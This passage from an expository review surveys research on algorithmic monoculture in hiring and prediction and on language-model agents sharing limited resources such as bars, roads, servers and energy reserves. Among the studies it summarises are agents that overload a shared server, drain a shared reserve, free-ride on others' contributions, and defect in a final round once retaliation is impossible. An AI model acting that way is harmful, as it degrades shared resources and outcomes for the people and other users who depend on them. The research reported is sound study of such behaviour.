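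It is unrealistic for a recruiter to rank people backward, but bias can cause milder violations of the condition. If the right order of two candidates is always at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the limit becomes 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², or about 2.6 when δ is 0.2.

Kleinberg and colleagues call their answer "rather reassuring", and it is reassuring that the limit doesn't grow with the number of firms, whereas the harm from new roads can grow with the size of a network. But an industry that lost half the value of its new employees would be in serious trouble, and the example they use to show that the limit is tight involves an upgrade that does nearly that much harm. Suppose 100 firms are hiring, and only two candidates have any value, one worth 100 and the other 95. A shared tool ranks both somewhere in the top 100, so the firms hire both, for a total of 195. A new tool always ranks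 the best candidate first but orders everyone else at random, in a pool so large that the firms almost certainly miss the candidate worth 95. Every firm adopts the new tool for the chance of choosing first and getting the best candidate, and the total falls to about 100.

Such extreme cases occur only when a tool is excellent at finding one person and useless for everyone else. The limit also assumes that no hire has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow employees who cost more than they produce, and shared rankings can then turn a positive total into a negative one.

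### When applicants also choose

Real applicants compare offers, and *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a large market in which they do. Each firm scores an applicant at their true value plus an error, makes offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and loses some of them to firms they prefer. If the firms evaluate applicants separately, an applicant gets a job when the highest of their scores passes the cutoff. Suppose each error is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10. With hundreds of firms, nearly everyone's highest score is close to their true value plus 10, so the highest scores put applicants in almost exactly the right order. Together, the firms hire almost only the best applicants, even though each firm's own scores are poor. If all the firms share one score, an applicant with a bad error has the same low score everywhere, and adding firms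 doesn't help.

This advantage depends on extreme errors being rare. If they are common enough, the highest score mostly reflects luck. Hedden and Raghavan note in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that separate evaluation then approaches a lottery.

Applicants' interests differ from the firms'. Because the number of jobs is fixed, a shared score leaves no more people unemployed than separate scores do, though more of the best applicants go unhired. Applicants who pass the cutoff get offers from every firm and can take their first choice. Peng and Garg impose the shared score on firms rather than letting them choose it, so their result shows the harm monoculture does but not that firms would adopt it on their own.

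Hedden and Raghavan (a co-author of the 2021 article) now think monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Human recruiters also make similar mistakes, such as overrating attractive people, so their judgments are less independent than these models assume. A firm can also profit by finding good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks. And a vendor could average many separate evaluations into one score. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared such an average hired slightly better people than firms that each used their own evaluation, and both did better than firms that shared a single evaluation. They concede that collecting many evaluations may cost too much. The objection they find most compelling is that a shared system may never correct an early mistake, because it stops showing recruiters the people it has underrated.

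### Evidence from hiring

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used one vendor, pymetrics, whose algorithms screened applicants by scoring how they played a set of online games. Of the people who applied for four positions, the algorithms rejected 10 percent for all four. If each application had independently faced the average rejection rate of 42 percent, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Even among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms rejected 4 percent for all ten.

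For comparison, the researchers reanalyzed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and found no more repeated rejection than expected by chance. But the invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, so companies had less reason to agree about them. Repeated rejection can also be correct, since some people may be unsuited to all the jobs they apply for. Testing for the paradox would require comparing how well people perform after being hired with shared and with separate tools, and the pymetrics data don't include that comparison.

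Employers are now replacing such systems with language models, which also tend to err alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed. More accurate models agreed more often. They then simulated a job market using real résumés rated by both people and 20 models. Judged by the human ratings, firms made their worst hires when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They made their best hires when each used one of the latest models from five companies, even though those models agreed more than a random selection would. In this test, the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

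*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants by their qualifications, but it also made their decisions more alike. The share of invented applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. Most models also became less likely to choose older applicants, who would then face the same bias from one employer to the next.

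### Better predictions, worse service

Competitors can also become alike without sharing a ranking, because better data lead them all to the same answer. Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, show how this can hurt customers. In a restated version of their example, three search services each return one answer to the query "jaguar". Sixty percent of users want the animal and 40 percent want the car. Users go to a service that gives the answer they want, and choose at random if several do or none does. Each service wants as many users as possible.

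If the services know nothing else about a user, the best single answer is the animal, which is wrong 40 percent of the time. But if all three give that answer, each gets a third of the users, and one can raise its share to 40 percent by offering the car instead. The other two then have 30 percent each. Neither would gain by switching to the car too, since two services offering it would get only 20 percent each, so this is an equilibrium. Every user can now find the right answer, which makes the users' error rate zero.

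Now suppose better data let the services tell two equally large groups of users apart. In Group A, 60 percent want the car and 40 percent the animal. In Group B, 20 percent want the car and 80 percent the animal. The best single predictor now answers "car" for Group A and "animal" for Group B, and its error falls from 40 percent to 30. For Group A, the services still split between the two answers, so every user finds the right one. For Group B, a service that offered the car would get only 20 percent of the users, less than the third it gets by offering the animal. All three therefore offer the animal, and a fifth of Group B finds no service with the right answer, which raises the share of all users left without one from zero to 10 percent.

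A service would benefit from being the only one with the data. One of the two services offering the animal could raise its share from 30 to 35 percent if the others didn't change. But the services' shares always add up to 100 percent, so they can't all lose. The harm falls on users instead, so this case closely resembles a Braess-type paradox but isn't a true one. Users are still better off than with a single service, which would fail 30 percent of them.

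In general, when there are two possible answers and m equal services, some service offers the less popular answer if more than 1/m of the group wants it. With six services, one of them would again gain by offering the car to Group B. With only two, no minority is big enough to be worth serving alone, so better data always help users.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also tested the idea on 50,000 small photographs, each representing a user who wants it labeled correctly. Three to eight simulated providers built simple classifiers on top of the same image-recognition network and took turns adjusting them to win users, until their shares of users nearly stopped changing. The researchers repeated this with five networks of different quality. When sorting the pictures into two classes, three providers served users better with the VGG16 network than with AlexNet, although a single classifier could be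 more accurate with AlexNet. Five or eight providers served users better with AlexNet than with the more accurate ResNet50, but three or four served them better with ResNet50. With ten classes, providers served users better with ResNet18 than with the more accurate VGG16, for every number of providers tested.

These experiments assume that users can usually tell which provider is right. That is plausible for someone searching for a car, who can see at once that a page about cats is the wrong result. Someone asking for a medical diagnosis may not recognize the right answer among several, and would then benefit less from the variety of answers that better predictors remove.

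## 2024 to 2026: language-model agents sharing limited capacity

Better data led the competing search services to the same answer, and copies of one language model may likewise all choose the same server, charging point or road. A language-model agent is a program that describes its situation to a language model in words and carries out the action the model chooses. Researchers have studied groups of these agents in small congestion games, many of which are based on a puzzle about a bar.

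### The bar problem and the minority game

The economist W. Brian Arthur described the puzzle in 1994 and named it after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. A hundred people would each like to go on Thursday night, but they will enjoy it only if fewer than 60 go. They decide separately and know only how many came in past weeks. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because if they all expect an empty bar, they all go. In Arthur's simulations, people used many different forecasting rules, and average attendance settled near 60. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes the feedback that causes this, in which attendance below the limit leads more people's rules to send them to the bar, and attendance rises again.

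In 1997, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the puzzle into the minority game, in which an odd number of players repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side win. Simple players can do well as a group, but only if their strategies differ.

An early test with language models, *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), let 20 agents talk to one another. They formed social groups, and attendance hovered slightly above the bar's limit.

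### More overload than coin flips

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, asked whether more capable models share capacity better. They ran 43 games of 30 to 100 rounds with three or four agents. In each round, every agent either requested one unit of a resource ("going") or held back ("staying"). An agent won a point by going when requests were within capacity or by staying when they exceeded it, and otherwise lost a point. The agents knew the number of players, the capacity and how many agents had gone in recent rounds, and had instructions to win as often as possible.

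The main measure was the overload rate, the share of rounds in which demand exceeded capacity. With four agents and a capacity of 2, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) had an overload rate of 72.5 percent, compared with 53.8 percent for the smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku).

For comparison, Mori and Johnson used agents that ignore the past and each go with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N the number of agents, so that average demand equals capacity. With four agents and a capacity of 2, each goes with probability 1/2, so all 16 possible outcomes are equally likely. Three agents go in four of these outcomes and all four go in one, so the overload rate is 5/16, or 31.25 percent. With three agents and a capacity of 1, each goes with probability 1/3. The chance that nobody goes is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the chance that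 exactly one goes is 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 12/27, so the overload rate is the remaining 7/27, or 25.9 percent.

Both groups of models did much worse than this, and Mori and Johnson conclude that more intelligence can mean less safety. But tossing coins is a rule a planner would choose, and agents trying to win points have no reason to follow it. When the other three toss coins, an agent wins 50 percent of the time by always going and 31 percent of the time by tossing a coin too.

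A fairer comparison is the equilibrium of the same game. An agent that goes wins if at most C − 1 of the others go, and an agent that stays wins if at least C + 1 of them do. (If exactly C others go, it loses either way.) In a symmetric equilibrium, where all agents go with the same probability p, these two chances must be equal. With three agents and a capacity of 1, this means

(1 − p)² = p²,

so p is 1/2 and the overload rate is 50 percent. With four agents and a capacity of 2, it means

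(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³,

so p is about 0.653. The overload rate, 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, is then about 57 percent.

| Four agents, capacity 2 | How often an agent goes | Overload rate | How often an agent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips set to capacity | 50% | 31% | 31% |
| Symmetric equilibrium | 65% | 57% | 28% |

The smaller models, at 53.8 percent, therefore caused about as much overload as selfish players would at equilibrium. Most of the difference between their result and that of the coin flips is the usual difference between an equilibrium and an optimum.

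The larger models overloaded the system more often than they would in the symmetric equilibrium, but other equilibria are possible. If the same three agents go every round and the fourth stays, the system is always overloaded, yet nobody gains by switching, because an agent that stopped going would bring demand down to capacity and lose its point for staying. Nobody gains by switching when the same two agents go every round either, and then the system is never overloaded. So a high overload rate doesn't by itself show that the agents played badly.

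Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to agents that reason alike and therefore act together. If any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand is Np(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)ρ], so with four agents a correlation of 0.5 makes it 2.5 times as large. Correlation can't fully explain the overloads, though, because an overload takes at least three of the four agents. If demand averaged two agents per round, overloads could occur in at most two-thirds of rounds, however correlated the choices were. The larger models had overloads in 72.5 percent of rounds, so their average demand must have exceeded capacity.

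The comparison between model sizes is also weak. The runs differed in the agents' instructions and in how Mori and Johnson added randomness, as well as in model size, and the two report no margins of error. Changing the instructions shifted the overload rate by more than three times the gap between large and small models. With three agents on larger models and a capacity of 1, the rate was 25 percent when the prompt described all the agents as cautious, 70 percent when it described them as contrarian, 81 percent when it told them to follow trends, and 89 percent when it described them as optimists who expect the bar not to be crowded.

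Some of the figures are inconsistent too. Mori and Johnson sort the agents into three "tribes", which are statistical categories made up mostly of agents from separate runs that never met. In the large-model runs with four agents, 19 of the 20 agents belong to a tribe whose members took part in an overload in 20.6 percent of rounds on average. But at an overload rate of 72.5 percent, the average agent must take part in an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. If the 20.6 and 72.5 percent figures describe the same runs, at least one is wrong. All six models are also out of date, so the study is weak evidence about the agents that companies use at the end of 2026.

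### Seven tiny models and a reversal at half capacity

A companion article by one of the same researchers, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), reports that more sophisticated agents worsen collective outcomes when a resource is scarce and improve them when it is plentiful. The models had 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough to run on a phone or a pump. Seven agents competed for a resource with a capacity between 1 and 6.

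These agents don't reason in words. Each model receives a list of recent demand figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next digit. A separate program adds up the probabilities of all the digits that are within capacity. This total, q, is the model's estimate of the chance that there will be room. The agent then goes with probability

d·q + (1 − d)·(1 − q),

where d is the agent's disposition. An agent with d = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with d = 0 does the opposite.

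Johnson compares five levels of sophistication. Level 1 is a set of identical agents, and level 2 lets identical agents adjust their dispositions by trial and error. Level 3 uses different models without this learning, level 4 adds the learning, and level 5 also adds groups that agents join or leave. Level 1 had the least overload when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and levels 4 and 5 had the least when capacity was above that.

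But level 1 agents go with probability C/N, the same coin flips as before, and don't use a language model's forecasts. Johnson therefore gave them the right access probability. The more sophisticated agents are not given this probability. At levels 4 and 5, the starting dispositions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so if all the models made the same forecast, the average agent would go half the time, whatever the capacity.

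That alone would produce a reversal. These are the overload rates for seven agents that use no model:

| Capacity | Each goes with probability C/7 | Each goes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between capacities of 3 and 4, where Johnson's curves also cross. At a capacity of 1, his level 5 agents had an overload rate of 91.5 percent, close to the 94 percent for agents that flip fair coins. So the reversal may have little to do with intelligence. The first rule sets average demand equal to capacity, and demand exceeds capacity about a third of the time. The second sets average demand at half the number of agents, which is far too high when there is room for one and very safe when there is room for six.

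Grouping itself reduced the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 2. It split the seven agents into blocs of about three that tended to act against each other, which kept all seven from going at once.

Johnson also reports that some agents "profit handsomely" while the system fails. At a capacity of 1, these agents, which follow their forecasts, won 84 percent of rounds. Because the system was overloaded almost constantly, they must have won mostly by staying out, which earns a point but none of the resource.

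Johnson advises a city with seven electric vehicles and two charging stations to install identical cheap software. This would work only if the software were given both numbers and made each vehicle try to charge two-sevenths of the time. A booking system would use the same information and avoid overloads altogether.

### A warning that fills one road

The most informative test so far uses two identical roads and newer models. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, 50 agents built on GPT-5.4-mini choose a road each day for 60 days. A road with n of the N drivers on it takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. That split is both the equilibrium and the optimum. Each agent sees its own last five trips and, depending on the condition, a daily message to all drivers:

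| Daily message | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Average trip, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 |
| Yesterday's time on each road | 69% | 71 |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 54% | 64 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many others may follow it | 4% | 95 |

Without a message, nearly all the agents switched roads every morning, like the fast learners who overshoot on two identical roads. With the warning, about 96 percent of them stayed on one crowded road because they expected the others to leave it. When 47 agents are on that road and three are on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, while an agent that switched alone would need 26.4. This is far from an equilibrium, but none of the ten groups left it in 100 rounds.

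In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents received yesterday's times, warning five agents cut the average trip from 71 minutes to 65, but warning 15 raised it to 80 and warning all 20 raised it to 95. A lone warned agent would usually gain, because the others overreact to yesterday's times and crowd onto the road that was emptier, so the warning counts as an upgrade in that setting. Like the app that shows a shortcut, it helps when a few agents have it and hurts when all of them do. Unlike the app's users on Braess's network, who end up at a bad equilibrium, the warned agents fail to reach a good one.

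Better models did not reliably solve the problem. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason before answering cut the average trip under the warning from 91.5 minutes to 70 with a little reasoning and 74.7 with more. But agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning. With only the tip, their trips averaged 92.4 minutes, compared with 64 for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents also avoided the emptier road more when warned, but this added only about 3 and 5 minutes to their trips, respectively. All the prompts told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to overthink their choice of road.

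Twelve groups of 20 people did well in the same game, averaging 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people consistently followed the warning and others consistently went against it, so traffic stayed nearly balanced between the roads. Almost all the GPT agents, by contrast, responded in the same way.

Ezaki and colleagues then put people and GPT-5.4-mini agents in the same groups, again with the warning. With five agents and 15 people, both averaged about 61 minutes. With 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. Someone who sent an agent to drive in that group would have had a longer trip than those who drove themselves. The group's overall average was still 71 minutes, much shorter than the 96 minutes of an all-agent group.

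### Braess's network with better feedback

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, tested the same agents on two identical roads, where coming closer to equilibrium saves them time, and on Braess's network, where it loses them time. They reran the experiment by Rapoport and colleagues, replacing the students with 18 GPT-4o agents. As in the original experiment, adding the free link raises the points an agent loses per trip at equilibrium from 300 to 360.

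The researchers varied what the agents could see of earlier rounds. Some received the full transcript and others a short summary. Some saw what they had earned and others their regret, here the extra amount that the best route would have earned them in that round. Some saw how many agents had taken each route and others only their own choice. The average number of agents using the link was:

| What each agent saw | Full transcript | Summary |
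|---|---|---|
| Earnings and everyone's routes | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Earnings and its own route | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret and everyone's routes | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret and its own route | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The students averaged 14.8. Regret feedback is more useful to an agent acting alone, because it shows how much a better choice would have saved, and the link is always the lowest-cost choice. But this feedback led nearly all the agents to take the link, where everyone's cost is 360.

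Without the link, summaries helped the agents spread over the two routes instead of rushing from one to the other, and earnings rose a great deal. But with the link, summaries generally lowered earnings. Like better information for the trial-and-error learners, summaries leave the equilibrium unchanged and only bring the agents closer to it.

A designer can also get agents' choices to settle without improving their reasoning. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, Sun and Li (2025) used one agent to represent each group of similar travelers and set the share of the group taking each route. Traffic kept fluctuating when the language model chose the new shares, but it settled near equilibrium on all three networks tested when the model only named the routes to use more and a fixed formula shifted the shares in smaller and smaller steps.

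Agents can also do worse when they see more of what others do. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten agents play six games for 20 rounds each. By default an agent saw only its own history and a summary of the group's last result. They then varied the number of links through which agents could see one another's past choices, from zero to all 90 possible.

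More links tended to help, or at least did no harm, in games where agents gain by doing the same thing or by sharing discoveries. They tended to lower the group's payoff in a version of the bar problem and in two games where agents can free-ride on others' contributions. In one of the latter two, the group did best with no links. Agents that saw more also copied more, which spread selfish behavior.

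Results in these three games also depended on which other agents each agent could see. They were worst when the agents formed two tight clusters with few links between them, where bad habits could take hold. Results varied within each game, though. All the agents also used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and agents using other models might copy less.

### Servers and energy reserves

Agents sometimes overuse a resource because overuse is the game's equilibrium. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulates five agents that share a server with 20 units of computing power. Each agent requests between 2 and 8 units per round. If the total requested, S, exceeds 20, the server multiplies each request by (20/S)². Five requests for 4 units use the server fully. If all five agents request 8, the total is 40 and each gets only 8 × (1/2)² = 2 units.

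An agent that maximizes only its own share should still ask for 8. If the other four ask for 4 each, it gets 8 × (20/24)² = 5.6 units instead of 4, while each of the others gets 2.8. A larger request increases an agent's share whenever its request is smaller than the others' total, which is always at least 8. So 8 is the best request whatever the others do, and in equilibrium each agent gets 2 units, half of what it would get if all five asked for 4.

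Huang and colleagues told the agents to do their own tasks well and to avoid overloading the server. One prompt put the agent's own task first, another put protecting the server first, and a third gave neither priority. The agents overloaded the server under all three prompts, though less when their own task did not come first. Huang and colleagues recommend hard limits or better coordination rules instead of relying on prompts. A limit of 4 units per agent would be enough here. The experiment shows an equilibrium worse than the optimum, but it doesn't test whether better agents would make the outcome worse.

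Agents can also use more of a shared resource than self-interest justifies. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes four households that share an energy reserve, each with an agent whose only goal is to keep that household's electricity on. The reserve refills fastest at a middle level, like a fish stock, and shrinks with heavy use. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with four copies of one model in each group.

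All three models kept the reserve healthy when the households' demand did not exceed the reserve's maximum refill rate. When demand was 20 percent above that rate, average requests in the first 12 rounds ranged from 1.04 to 1.48 times the maximum refill rate, depending on the model. The average reserve had fallen below its most productive level by rounds 5 to 7, which led to worse service later.

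The researchers calculated that four selfish households would preserve the reserve if each gave service in the next round 95 percent of the weight of service now. The agents' behavior was therefore not the result of rational selfishness. They acted more like households that care much less about the future, so an upgrade that made them plan further ahead could help all of them, even if they remained selfish. On the shared server, by contrast, an agent that planned its own request more carefully would still find that 8 is its best choice.

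### Does reasoning make agents less cooperative?

Public goods games test this. Suppose four players each have 20 tokens and can put any number into a shared pot. The organizer multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally, so a player gets back only 0.4 of each token they put in. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps all their tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs ends up with 44.

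*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared ordinary language models with models trained to reason at length before answering, in a game where players could join a group with penalties. The reasoning models lived off others' contributions much more often than the ordinary models, which almost never did. They were also less willing to join the group with penalties, and they earned less in total. This fits the idea that reasoning helps an agent see what benefits it individually. But the two kinds of model also differ in the rest of their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate reasoning as the cause.

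Who trains a model may matter more than how capable it is. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated 69 to 71.5 percent of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models did so 1.5 to 6.3 percent of the time. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If capability alone made agents selfish, models of similar ability would not differ this much.

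Reasoning can also help agents recognize when cooperating is in their interest. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 gave more weight to a partner's strategy than models without reasoning did. In a game where cooperating is best for each player and for the pair, all three cooperated every time, while the models without reasoning did not fully understand the game.

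In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that some agents cooperated when they had a selfish reason not to. Two agents built on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource worth 2 in total, and each received a share in proportion to its bid. At equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn a profit of 0.5. If both bid only 0.1, they still get half each and earn 0.9. Agents told to maximize their profit in a single round moved to the equilibrium. Over ten rounds, agents with a different prompt lowered their bids together and came close to the best joint result.

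However, that prompt included an explanation that lower bids on both sides would benefit everyone, and advice to match low bids and punish high ones. So the experiment shows that agents can carry out a cooperative plan, but it is weaker evidence that they would think of one themselves.

Yao and colleagues also had two agents play a game like the earlier one in which two firms choose how much to produce. Both agents started at the equilibrium output of 5 units and within five rounds cut it to 3.75, the level that was best for the two together. In a test of behavior near the end of the game, one agent raised its output in the ninth round and acted purely in its own interest in the tenth, when the other could no longer retaliate.

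With more than two agents, cooperation also depended on each agent seeing every other agent's choice, and it broke down when agents saw only the total. An agent can calculate its own profit from the total, but it can't tell who is holding back and who is cheating. Ilami and Heydari found that seeing others' choices made agents copy selfish behavior, so the same information can support or undermine cooperation, depending on how agents use it. Agents that share a real server or charging network might see only how busy it is, and would then have trouble sustaining the kind of cooperation that Yao and colleagues observed.
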